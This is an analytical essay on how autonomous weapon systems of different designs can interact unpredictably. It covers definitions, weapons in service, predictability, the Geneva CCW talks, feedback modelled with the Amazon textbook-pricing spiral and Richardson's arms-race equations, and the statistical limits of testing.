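# Interacting autonomous weapons: predictability, safety and what regulation should cover

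## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what does it mean for one to be predictable?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. Engaging a target means applying force to it, for instance by shooting at it or flying into it. Navies have relied on such weapons since the 1980s, mostly guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and the war in Ukraine has brought similar functions to cheap drones that armies buy in very large numbers. States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 but have not agreed on a treaty.

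*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how these weapons work. Sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. Software compares the measurements with a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing the weapon is meant to attack, and the weapon attacks if they match. The person who switches the weapon on therefore knows roughly what sort of object it will strike, but not which one, or exactly when and where.

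This definition does not require artificial intelligence. Even a landmine meets it in a crude way, with a pressure plate as the sensor and a weight as the profile. Some scholars find that too broad. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) treats the fixed guns on ships as precursors, "automatic" machines that repeat pre-programmed actions in a controlled setting, and reserves "autonomous" for weapons that will operate in open and changing surroundings. The distinction is real, but the broader definition is more useful for examining what happens when two weapons meet, because a simple machine that fires on a sensor match can set off another machine just as well as a sophisticated one can.

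Remotely piloted weapons fall outside the definition. The armed drones familiar from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq may fly and navigate by themselves, but a human operator picks the target and decides when to fire. Software that only advises people falls outside it too, even when it recommends targets. Exactly the same recognition program can sit on either side of this line, and the line matters because of what an error leads to. In an adviser, a misidentified truck is a bad suggestion that somebody may catch. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) follows the same program into a weapon with authority to engage, where the misidentification can become a mistaken attack that nobody could have foreseen. (Advisers have troubles of their own. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models as military advisers,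 describes outputs that people struggle to anticipate even when the model functions as designed.)

Negotiators in Geneva have spent years on the wording of this boundary. Their draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The word "identify" was missing from an earlier version, and Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, recorded its return. On 4 September 2026 the chair read his understanding of the paragraph into the record. According to the UN's automatic transcript, he said that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its makers' purpose, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on purpose. He also said that when the people planning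 an attack have themselves picked out a particular formation of vehicles, as often happens in practice, a weapon that then attacks that formation may fall outside the characterisation. If they have named only a class, such as "tanks", and the system determines which tanks to attack, it falls within the characterisation.

Defining autonomous weapons by capability makes them hard to identify by sight. Many weapons have both a manual and an autonomous mode, and the ICRC observed in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) that a software upgrade alone could turn a remote-controlled weapon into an autonomous one. A warship's crew watching a foreign drone approach cannot tell from its shape whether a pilot is flying it.

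### What is in service

Ship and base defences are the oldest kind of autonomous weapon. The American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper are guns that track and fire at incoming missiles faster than a crew could aim, and armies mount similar, smaller systems on tanks. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why such weapons have worried lawyers comparatively little. The gun is in a fixed position, so its users know roughly where it will fire. They are next to it and notice when the surroundings change. The target profile is also very simple, since the gun fires at projectiles in the sky.

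Loitering munitions lack most of those advantages. A cross between a missile and a drone, they circle over an area until their sensors find a match, then dive on it. Some have an autonomous mode for attacking radars, which they identify by a radio signature loaded before launch. The target profile is still simple, but the weapon moves around far from the people who launched it.

Interceptor drones are small aircraft that ram other drones or explode beside them. Ukraine uses them against Russian attack drones because a conventional air defence missile can cost far more than the drone it destroys. In many interceptors, a pilot flies most of the route and software takes over for the last stretch.

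Attack drones with automated terminal guidance, the fourth kind, divide the work in the same way. The pilot chooses a target on a screen, the software locks on, and the drone completes its dive even if jamming cuts the radio link. Under the ICRC definition, locking on to a target that a person has already chosen does not make a weapon autonomous, which means many of the "AI drones" in news reports are not autonomous weapons. But such drones can easily become autonomous. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. No operator any more"), a report for Radio Svoboda in October 2026, Martyshchenko quotes an enthusiastic user who says that you may not even see the target yourself, while the software picks it out from a kilometre away and puts a square around it. Here the software identifies the target and the pilot only accepts it. If the pilot's acceptance were not required,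 the drone would be an autonomous weapon system.

The standard count of weapons with some autonomy in targeting dates from 2017, when the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found 154 such systems. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, and another 50 recognised targets automatically but left the attack to an operator. The figures count types of weapon, not numbers in the field, and predate nearly everything that has happened in Ukraine. In March 2026 the ICRC still described typical use as narrow, with armed forces aiming autonomous weapons at missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and a human supervisor able to intervene in almost all of them. It also saw armed forces loosening those limits. The technology is often modest too. Cummings (2026), writing for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that the vast majority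 of AI in weapons still follows explicit rules, although serious efforts are under way to add neural networks, which learn patterns from data.

Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, reported in February that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line, though a person may well be piloting them remotely. In September the Ukrainian news agency УНН, in *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026), described AI that helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but added that it could not yet fully replace the operator. The Radio Svoboda headline a few weeks later goes further. The likeliest reading seems to be that some units complete some attacks without an operator while most do not, in which case both reports can be true. Nobody outside the two armies knows the proportion, and armies have reasons both to exaggerate it and to hide it. The trend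 towards autonomy is clearer, because jamming gives an advantage to drones that can work without a radio link. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that incentives like this will replace human targeting altogether.

### Lethal, safe, reliable, predictable

Discussions of military AI tend to conflate several properties. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of transparency in these systems, treats explainability, understandability, predictability and reliability as dimensions of one idea. For weapons that encounter other weapons, it is useful to distinguish four properties.

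Lethality concerns whether a weapon kills people. The Geneva talks are about "lethal" autonomous weapons, and states dispute whether that word limits which weapons the talks cover. Safety concerns harm that the weapon's own side did not intend, above all unintended engagements, which are attacks on things the operators did not mean to attack (as when American Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003). Reliability is how consistently a system does what its makers designed it to do, and it can be expressed as a failure rate. Predictability is how far a particular person can foresee a system's actions and their effects in a particular setting.

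An anti-radar loitering munition, one of the ICRC's own examples, can be reliable without its effects being predictable. If it detects the right kind of radar signal and destroys the source 99 times out of 100, it is highly reliable. Its users also know in advance the exact rule it follows, which is to attack only that signature. Yet they cannot say which radar it will hit, when, or who will be standing nearby. The munition is therefore highly predictable in what the ICRC calls the narrow sense, because its users know the rule, but not very predictable in the broad sense, because they do not know the outcome.

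The same munition is nominally non-lethal, because it is an anti-materiel weapon, one aimed at objects, and its target is an antenna and some electronics. But there may be a crew in the cabin underneath. The radar may also be guiding airliners, or it may belong to a country that is not in the war, in which case destroying it could be a grave matter even if nobody is hurt. In these cases a more reliable weapon is more dangerous, because a dud would do no harm.

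A weapon can also be unreliable but predictable. Artillery crews who know that one shell in ten fails to explode can plan around the failures quite well.

An autonomous weapon can surprise its owners while working perfectly, although engineers and military staffs often treat surprising behaviour as a malfunction that better engineering will remove. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) measure predictability by how well someone can say beforehand what a system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, takes a similar approach to safety. Scharre assumes that the weapon can do its basic job lawfully under most conditions, and examines the danger that remains. He grants that the assumption is contestable, but it helps to keep the question of whether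 the weapons are safe separate from how well they work.

### Predictable to whom?

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes technical predictability from operational predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs a task as well in use as it did in testing, in earlier missions or on its training data. It is operationally predictable if people can anticipate its individual actions on a given mission.

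A drone that maps tunnels may have high technical predictability, in that it almost always finds its way through and returns with an accurate map. Its operators still cannot predict whether it will turn left or right at the first junction, because they are using it to map a tunnel whose layout they do not know. Any autonomous system therefore has some operational unpredictability, which increases when the system has more options, runs for longer, covers more ground or works in busier surroundings.

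Technical predictability is close to what other writers call reliability, and testing can measure it to some extent. In later work on data problems, however, UNIDIR warns that autonomous systems may not repeat their test performance in combat, where conditions are harsh and opponents interfere. Operational predictability is harder to assess because much of it depends on things outside the machine. If somebody else's drone were also moving about in the previously empty tunnel, the first drone's technical record would be unchanged, but its next move would be harder to predict.

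Predictability also depends on who is making the prediction. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) conclude in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of the institute's research, that a system's predictability and understandability (how far people can grasp why it behaves as it does) vary with its surroundings and with how well the people involved understand it, so neither can be measured once and for all. A claim that a weapon is predictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom and in what setting.

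The designers know the code and the test results, but not where the weapon will end up or what it will encounter there. If it uses machine learning, they may also be unable to explain why it classifies one object as a truck and another as a bus. Their knowledge can also become outdated. In IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the ethicist Wendell Wallach pointed out that each new task a learning system learns can change how it behaves.

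Operators know the local conditions but usually know much less about the software. Kayser and Pletsch think this is acceptable up to a point, and compare it to driving, where a driver needs to know what the pedals do but not how combustion works. Similarly, a weapon's operator needs to know what could trigger an attack and how to limit the time, area and types of target. They also warn that there is no single "user". Intelligence officers, legal advisers, commanders and operators each have part of the relevant knowledge, and all of them may understand their own part while nobody can foresee the result.

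A commander needs the range of possible outcomes to be known and tolerable, but does not need a forecast of each move. For example, it may hardly matter to her which of twenty munitions hits which vehicle, provided that all twenty stay inside the area she has set and attack only military targets. The ICRC derives a strict version of this requirement from existing law: commanders must be able to assess every possible strike, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active.

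An autonomous weapon should be as unpredictable as possible to an adversary. An enemy who knows what triggers an attack can avoid the trigger or produce it somewhere harmless. If a munition homes on a certain radar signal, a cheap transmitter in an empty field will attract it. If a ship's gun always engages the nearest missile first, an attacker can plan the order in which its missiles arrive. Learning systems are especially vulnerable. A report for the RCRC Conference (2022), a meeting of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, describes image recognition as brittle and open to manipulation by opponents' countermeasures. Researchers writing for Brookings (2020) also expect adversaries to target the human judgement on which military AI depends.

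A weapon can be predictable to its own side but not to the enemy in two main ways. One is secrecy, where commanders know the weapon's rules of behaviour and the enemy does not. The other is randomness within limits, as when a drone weaves unpredictably on its approach but never leaves a set corridor. Its operator cannot predict the next turn any better than the enemy can, but she knows where the corridor is. Armed forces mostly hide how their weapons respond, and they have good reasons to. One exception is a defence that fires on anything crossing a certain line, which can only deter an enemy that knows where the line is.

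Even if each side's commanders understand their own weapon, at least against the opponents they imagined when they tested it, problems can arise when the two weapons meet. In such an encounter, systems of different designs sense and respond to one another, and neither side fully knows how the other's weapon will respond to its own, or how its own will respond in turn.

### The law and the Geneva talks

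International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how parties fight a war, including which weapons and attacks it allows. It requires them to distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions. It applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others, and it requires people to make these judgements.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one that bans blinding lasers. It has 128 states parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up a decision.

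The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is the CCW body that has dealt with autonomous weapons since 2017. Opening its August 2026 session, the chair said its task was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2026). The group drafts the content of possible rules, while states leave open whether those rules will be binding.

Opposition from the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty at the CCW's review conference in November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) that the experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be legally binding.

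Armed forces continue to field autonomous weapons, with each side testing its own and hiding it from the other. What happens when two such designs meet? Should rules cover only weapons that kill people, or also require weapons that target other machines to be safe and predictable?

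## How can two weapons that each work as designed produce a result nobody intended?

When two autonomous weapons of different designs meet, each detects and responds to the other's behaviour, including the other's responses to its own actions. This feedback can make the pair do things that neither does alone.

Suppose a warship's air defence follows two rules. It points a tracking radar, the narrow-beam kind that guns and missiles need for aiming, at any unknown aircraft within ten kilometres, and it fires if the aircraft then turns towards the ship. Another country's patrol drone is programmed to fly closer and photograph the source when an unfamiliar tracking radar locks on to it. The ship's designers tested their defence on passing airliners, which the radar tracked until they had flown by. The drone's designers tested it against coastal radars at home, where it took its photographs and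 left. When the ship and drone meet at sea, the radar locks on, the drone turns towards the ship to photograph the source, and the ship fires.

An investigator who examined either system on its own would find no fault. The drone was unarmed, and the ship's crew would have believed beforehand that their defence fired only at attackers. Nobody could have foreseen the result without comparing the two systems' rules, and neither navy had the other's.

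### Early versions of the argument

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, raised this problem early but briefly in *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous* (Sharkey, 2011). He argued mainly that robots cannot tell civilians from combatants. He had counted 51 countries that had bought or were developing military robots, and he complained in his closing lines that they were doing so without any international discussion of how all the algorithms would interact.

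The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, unrelated to the Red Cross's ICRC), which Sharkey and three other academics had founded in 2009, raised the same concern in *The Scientists' Call* (2012), a petition for a ban signed by more than 270 engineers and computing experts. It warns that interactions between devices running complex algorithms could be unstable, and could start or escalate conflicts or harm civilians, but it does not explain how.

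Sharkey argued in *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* (*Scientific American*, February 2020) that "no one knows or can know" what will happen when enemy autonomous weapons confront each other. Predicting the encounter would require knowing both weapons' combat algorithms, he reasoned, and every state will hide its algorithms from its enemies.

That conclusion is too strong. If a loitering munition built to attack a certain radar signal meets a radar that emits it, the munition will dive, and we can predict this without seeing the source code. Secrecy also explains less than Sharkey suggests. *Never mind killer robots* (Yasseri, 2017) describes a study of bots, programs that edit Wikipedia automatically. Their code is open to anyone, their owners all want a better encyclopaedia, and the bots follow well-established rules. Yet Yasseri and his colleagues found pairs of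 bots that had spent several years undoing each other's edits without anybody noticing. The bots had separate owners, and no one was responsible for the pair.

A weaker version of Sharkey's argument holds despite both objections. Designers who cannot see a rival's rules cannot rule out that those rules will combine badly with their own, and military secrecy prevents the most obvious way of finding out.

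In a 2016 report for CNAS, Scharre assessed the risk of an autonomous weapon by how much damage it could do between the moment it begins to act against its operators' intentions and the moment somebody stops it. That damage depends on the warhead, the speed of engagement, the ammunition aboard and the distance the weapon can travel. Scharre also pointed out that everyone who works in a nuclear power station is trying to keep it safe, whereas a weapon operates among people who are trying to defeat it. He listed unanticipated interactions between adversaries' systems among the resulting hazards, and observed that rivals are unlikely to share their algorithms. Regulators can halt trading on a stock exchange when automated traders set each other off, but nobody has equivalent authority in a war.

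He also noted that copies of a program share its flaws, so a thousand identical drones may well make the same mistake in the same way, which a thousand soldiers rarely would. Likewise, if the ship and the drone in the example clash once, other pairs of the same models will probably clash when they meet, perhaps in several places on the same afternoon.

UNIDIR started from a theory of industrial accidents by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled". In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between the parts, so a failure in one passes straight to the next. UNIDIR researcher John Borrie applied this idea to weapons in a 2014 talk, and the institute's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) developed it. The unsigned paper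 draws on a meeting of experts that included Borrie, Scharre and Wallach. It is mainly concerned with hidden interactions, in which parts of a system affect one another in a loop that the operators cannot observe and must infer. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, as Scharre recounts, the automatic safety devices and the staff had all reacted within 13 seconds, but the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open.

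Most of the UNIDIR paper concerns interactions inside a single system, and it includes inadvertent interactions with an adversary's machines as one entry in a diagram of possible causes of failure. But its reasoning readily extends to an encounter between two weapons, because during the encounter they form one tightly coupled system that nobody designed. Each side's operators have instruments to monitor only their own half of that system.

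Scharre and UNIDIR disagree about how far people can help. Scharre wants a person to approve each engagement wherever possible, because the pause between shots stops a single error from becoming a series. UNIDIR doubts that teams of humans and machines can prevent accidents by themselves. Automation can leave operators with more work and a poorer grasp of events, and a commander may prefer radio silence to supervision. Each seems right about a different part of the problem. An operator who sees only part of the encounter may well approve a mistaken first shot, as people did with the American Patriot air defence missile in 2003, but she can withhold the second without understanding what went wrong.

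### Defensive moves that look like attacks

A radar crew may lock on to an aircraft to fire at it or only to identify it, and the aircraft's receiver registers the same beam in both cases. In Iraq in 2003, an American F-16 pilot fired at a radar that had locked on to his aircraft. The radar belonged to an American Patriot battery. He destroyed it, but nobody died. In that case a person interpreted the signal, but a designer could easily program an armed drone to fire immediately at a radar that locks on to it.

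Many precautions can look like preparations for an attack. Spreading drones out makes them harder to destroy, but a commander might also do it just before attacking. Interceptors that take off to guard a base appear on the neighbour's radar as aircraft approaching the border.

No sensor measures whether a move is defensive, because that depends on intent. People guess at intent from context. For example, the other side has announced an exercise, its foreign minister is visiting, or five missiles are far too few for a first strike. Software can use such context only if its designers thought to include it.

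### Interference

Two systems can also interfere with each other without either one responding to the other as an opponent. For example, radars operating close together can create false readings. In the same war, a Patriot battery detected an incoming missile that did not exist. Scharre reports that the likely cause was electromagnetic interference, possibly because the army had arranged its radars unusually. Those radars belonged to one army, whose engineers could share information afterwards, whereas rival forces have no common plan for who uses which frequencies.

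Decoys can also cause unintended attacks. A ship may tow a transmitter that imitates a warship's radar to draw missiles away. If a third country's loitering munition is circling nearby with that radar signature in its memory, the decoy can trigger an attack when the munition would otherwise have found no target. The third country would then have attacked a ship it did not know was there, from a state with which it had no dispute.

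Jamming, which blocks radio signals, can turn a supervised weapon into one that acts alone. Suppose a base jams an approaching drone to protect itself. The drone's operator, who might have called off the attack, can no longer reach it, so what happens next depends on the drone's design. CNAS distinguishes weapons that stop engaging when they lose contact from those that "fail deadly", meaning that they carry on alone. If the drone is fail-deadly, the base has cut off its human supervisor and the attack continues. An intermediate design attacks only targets that people approved before the mission but may still defend itself. A drone of this kind has to decide without human help what counts as an attack on itself, using evidence that can be as ambiguous as a radar lock.

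The effects of spoofing, the sending of false signals, are even harder to contain. Sharkey notes in Scientific American that a strong false GPS signal can steer machines off course and into buildings. A transmitter meant to mislead one enemy drone will also mislead any other receiver in range that relies on the same signal.

### Rules that do not fit together

When two ships meet head-on, the international collision rules require both to turn to starboard (right) so that they pass safely. One navy's robot boat might follow this rule, while another navy's is programmed to avoid unknown vessels by turning towards more open water. If that water lies to the second boat's port (left), both boats turn towards the same side, because they are facing each other, and into each other's path. Each boat's sensors still detect an obstacle ahead, so each turns further the same way, and the boats can collide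 even though both are following their instructions.

Yasseri makes a similar point about self-driving cars. A car trained in Germany and driving in Italy would meet cars trained on different habits, and nobody yet knew how they would behave together at a crossroads. Human drivers have trouble abroad too, but they adapt fairly quickly and can wave each other through. Robot boats from rival navies have no agreed way to signal that another boat can go first.

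Identification raises the same difficulty. Military aircraft use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radar sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile, but it may also have a broken transponder or come from a neutral country that uses different codes. If one side's air defence classifies an aircraft as hostile after three unanswered signals, and the other side's drones are programmed not to transmit anything near a foreign radar, the defence will classify all of those drones as hostile, even those that are only collecting weather data.

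This also happens between allies. Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have protected the British Tornado that a US Patriot battery shot down in 2003, but it failed, and exercises had repeatedly shown that it performed poorly. If forces that share codes, exercises and a headquarters cannot identify each other reliably, rivals that share none of these should expect worse.

### Feedback, and the price of a book about flies

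A single exchange can be enough to cause harm. In a feedback loop, each response triggers another, and the responses may grow larger. The clearest example comes from bookselling. In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at about $35. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91.

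In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes checking the book's page every day and working out how two sellers were setting their prices. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Both sellers had plausible reasons. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rivals. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its good customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have to buy profnath's copy and send it on, so it needed to charge more than profnath did.

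One round consists of both price changes, so each round multiplies the price by both factors:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The price therefore rose by about 27 per cent a day and doubled roughly every three days. Eisen recorded bordeebook's price as $3,536,675.57 on his second day, and eight more rounds from there give $23.7 million, the peak reached on 18 April. If the climb had begun at an ordinary price of about $135, it would have taken some 51 rounds, or seven weeks without anyone checking the price.

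Neither rule does any harm against a rival who keeps a fixed price. The table shows what each rule would do against various competitors, calculated from Eisen's two factors.

| Seller's rule | Competitor | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 × rival | Holds its price at $50 | Settles at $49.92 |
| 1.270589 × rival | Holds its price at $50 | Settles at $63.53 |
| 0.9983 × rival | Uses the same rule | Both prices sink, halving about every 204 rounds |
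| 1.270589 × rival | Uses the same rule | Both prices double in about a round and a half |
| 0.9983 × rival | Uses 1.270589 × rival | Both prices double about every three rounds |

Whether either pricing program was safe depended on the multiplier the other used. If profnath's owner had tested its program against a copy of itself, the worst result would have been a slow slide in price, with no sign that a book could end up costing 23 million dollars. Bordeebook's program would have failed the same test at once, but with a competitor that priced below about 0.787 times bordeebook's price, both prices would have fallen.

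Sharkey also uses this case, and attributes the spiral to the sellers not knowing each other's strategies. But the prices were public, and Eisen, an outsider, worked out both formulas to several decimal places within days. He and his friends then began looking for ways to exploit them. The sellers could have discovered what was happening but had not looked, and neither had set an upper limit on its program's prices. An army would have a harder time, because it cannot observe a rival's system on a public web page, and the first exchanges it sees may already involve weapons.

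Now carry the arithmetic over to a purely hypothetical military case. Two automated systems face each other, and each full exchange multiplies the scale of the response by 1.2684, exactly as on Amazon. The systems take half a second over each exchange instead of a day, so that 20 exchanges fit into ten seconds. Then

1.2684²⁰ ≈ 116

and whatever they were doing at the start, they are doing 116 times as much of it ten seconds later. No real weapon has supplied these figures. The result is also extremely sensitive to the first one: at a factor of 1.1 per exchange, the response grows less than sevenfold in the same time, and at 0.9 it shrinks to an eighth.

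Two systems can escalate even when neither designer is aggressive. Suppose each side's border system is programmed to keep ten per cent more drones in the air than it counts on the other side, a rule many commanders would call prudent. Each time both systems respond in turn, the number of drones on each side grows by a factor of 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21.

### Richardson's equations

Real systems do more than multiply. They also calm down when nothing further happens. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who had driven ambulances in the First World War, wrote down a pair of equations for arms races between states that include both tendencies:

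dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the first side's level of armament and y is the second side's. For an encounter between weapons, x and y can be levels of hostile activity, such as the number of drones in the air. Time is t, and dx/dt is how fast x is changing. The positive reaction rates k and l measure how strongly the first side responds to y and how strongly the second responds to x. The positive restraint rates a and b measure how strongly each side's own level pulls itself back down. Richardson had cost and fatigue in mind, but in a weapon the restraint could be a rule to stand down after a quiet interval. The constants g and h are pushes that would exist even if the other side's level were zero. Richardson called them grievances, and a standing order to patrol would have the same effect.

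The two sides are in balance when neither level is changing. Setting both equations to zero gives ax = ky + g and by = lx + h, and solving these together gives

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

Will the pair return to this balance after a disturbance? Let u and v be the distances of x and y from their balance values. The constants g and h cancel out, leaving du/dt = kv − au and dv/dt = lu − bv. Suppose that both distances change in proportion to e^(λt), which grows if λ is positive and dies away if λ is negative. Substituting this into the two equations gives (λ + a)(λ + b) = kl, or

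λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0

This has two solutions for λ. Both are real numbers, because (a − b)² + 4kl is positive. They add up to −(a + b), which is negative, and their product is ab − kl. If ab is larger than kl, the product is positive, so the solutions have the same sign, and since their sum is negative both must be negative. Every disturbance then dies away. If kl is larger than ab, one solution is positive, and almost any disturbance grows. So the pair is stable only if

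kl < ab

In words, the product of the two reaction rates must be smaller than the product of the two restraint rates.

Dividing the condition by ab gives (k/a) × (l/b) < 1. The ratio k/a is how much the first side's level eventually rises if the second side permanently adds one unit. The two ratios correspond to 0.9983 and 1.270589 in the bookshop example, and the outcome again depends on their product.

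The first side's designer controls k and a but not l and b, and if the rival keeps its software secret, she does not know l and b either. If her ratio is 0.8 and the opponent's is 0.9, the product is 0.72 and disturbances fade. If the opponent's ratio is 1.5, the product is 1.2 and disturbances grow, even though her software has not changed. She can make her weapon safe against more opponents by lowering her ratio. To make it safe against all of them, she would have to set k to zero, but then it would never react to the enemy and would be of little use as a defence.

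If both designers kept their ratios below one, the product would also be below one. But each ratio depends on the units. When one side counts drones and the other counts missiles, "respond less than proportionately" has no clear meaning until the two sides agree on how many drones equal a missile.

Even a stable pair can settle at far more drones than the standing orders alone would produce. Suppose a and b are 1 and the reaction rates are 0.8 and 1.2. The product of the rates is 0.96, so the pair is stable. The first side has a standing patrol order (g = 1) and the second has none (h = 0). If the second side never reacted, that order would keep one drone in the air. With the reactions included, the formulas give 25 drones on the first side and 30 on the second.

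### When only one side changes

Suppose those two forces have stayed at 25 and 30 drones for months, and everyone now considers this normal. Then the second side installs an update that raises its ratio from 1.2 to 1.3. The product of the two ratios rises from 0.96 to 1.04, and both sides' drone numbers begin to climb. The first side's system hasn't changed, so its engineers won't find the cause there.

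Learning can have this effect without anybody installing anything. In the patrol drone example, suppose the ship's defence is at first set only to track and never to fire. Over many flights, the drone's software learns that a radar lock has no consequences and that closer photographs earn a better score, so the drone flies closer. The ship's navy, worried by these approaches, switches on automatic firing. What the software learned about radar locks was accurate until then, but is now wrong.

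UNIDIR questions the common assurance that engineers can always inspect and correct the code. If a system adjusts its own parameters as it runs, engineers may not be able to tell from the code how it will behave, and it is unclear how well inspection would reveal hidden interactions. Yasseri reports that Wikipedia bots worked together much more efficiently in the German edition than in the Portuguese one, although the technology was similar and the rules were nearly the same. He attributes the difference to the people who ran the bots. If he is right, two weapons that have operated near each other without incident in one region may not do so in another, where different units operate them.

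### Where the model fails for weapons

Ammunition limits how far an exchange can escalate, unlike Richardson's levels, which can rise forever. A loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, so a loop that depends on a single one ends with that strike. Writing for CNAS, Scharre contrasts the Israeli Harpy, which can hit one radar, with a hypothetical reusable drone that carries several missiles and might attack one wrong target after another until it ran out of missiles. In the hypothetical case above, a side that began with one interceptor would need 116 after ten seconds. Few units have that many ready to launch, so the growth would stop early, though possibly only because every launcher was empty.

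Distance also affects how quickly the weapons can respond to each other. Radar beams, jamming and alert signals cross a battlefield almost instantly, but a drone flying at 50 metres a second needs more than three minutes to cover ten kilometres. The half-second exchange is therefore plausible for electronic responses but far too fast for most physical ones. These delays do not change the condition kl < ab, but they slow any growth, which gives people a chance to notice it.

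The equations also assume that each side responds in proportion, so that a tiny provocation brings a tiny reaction. Most weapons instead have thresholds, doing nothing until the sensor reading matches the target profile and then firing. Small disturbances that would grow in Richardson's model may therefore never set off anything in reality. But a pair of weapons that has ignored a hundred small disturbances may react violently to a slightly larger one, and operators could not foresee this from the pair's past behavior.

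People can break the loop, as someone did on Amazon. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed it down to $134.97. Correcting one seller's price corrected both, because the rival's rule tracked decreases as well as increases. Richardson's equations are also reversible, since the pressure on x falls when y falls. Combat is not reversible like this. A commander who orders her drones to turn back cannot undo a missile strike, and the other side's software may have no rule for standing down when she does.

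Many encounters will end without escalating because the aircraft fly out of range, restraint on both sides outweighs the reaction, or one system destroys the other. The encounter between the F-16 and the Patriot radar ended after one radar lock and one missile. The imaginary ship and drone also stop after a single shot, which wrecks the drone. Whether the incident ends there depends on whose drone it was and what other systems are monitoring the area. To learn in advance which pairs of weapons will escalate, engineers would have to test them together, but rival states do not share their weapons for testing.

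## How far can testing find these results in advance?

A test shows how a weapon behaves against the opponents and in the conditions that the testers can supply. In the earlier example, the designers tested the ship's air defence on airliners. However often they repeated that test, they could not have learned how the defence would treat a drone that flies towards radars, because they had no such drone.

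Testing a weapon against more opponents is difficult because there are too many combinations of weapons, the dangerous results may be rare, and rivals keep their designs secret. Mathematical proof can replace some testing, but a proof about one weapon depends on assumptions about the others. More computing power helps a great deal with the first two problems but much less with secrecy.

### Too many combinations

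If 30 designs of autonomous weapon are in service around the world, 435 different pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2) and 4,060 different groups of three (30 × 29 × 28 ÷ 6) could meet. Tests of pairs would miss some of what happens when three meet. For example, a drone and a ship may pass each other safely every time until a third country's jammer cuts the drone's radio link.

Software updates add many more pairs to test. If each design exists in five versions, every pair of designs becomes 25 pairs of versions, for a total of 435 × 25 = 10,875. That figure leaves out the weather, the terrain and the rules each commander has set for the day.

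A single navy has an easier task, because it only needs to test pairs that include its own weapon. If it owns one of the 30 designs, there are 29 foreign ones to test against. With five versions of each design, that makes 5 × 145 = 725 pairs of versions, and many of the foreign weapons will never come near its ships. But its results go out of date whenever a foreign navy updates its weapon's software, and foreign navies do not announce these updates.

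Ilachinski (2017) explained in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, written for the American research organisation CNA, that even one autonomous weapon has more possible behaviours than testers can cover. Nobody can search all the internal states of a complex autonomous system, and its behaviour also depends on its surroundings, which multiplies the cases to test. A weapon that learns in service also needs retesting at intervals.

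### Rare failures

Suppose that testers have brought two weapons together 300 times without trouble. If the true failure rate is p per encounter, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject any value of p that would make the observed result less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Three hundred trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 trials if one failure occurs.

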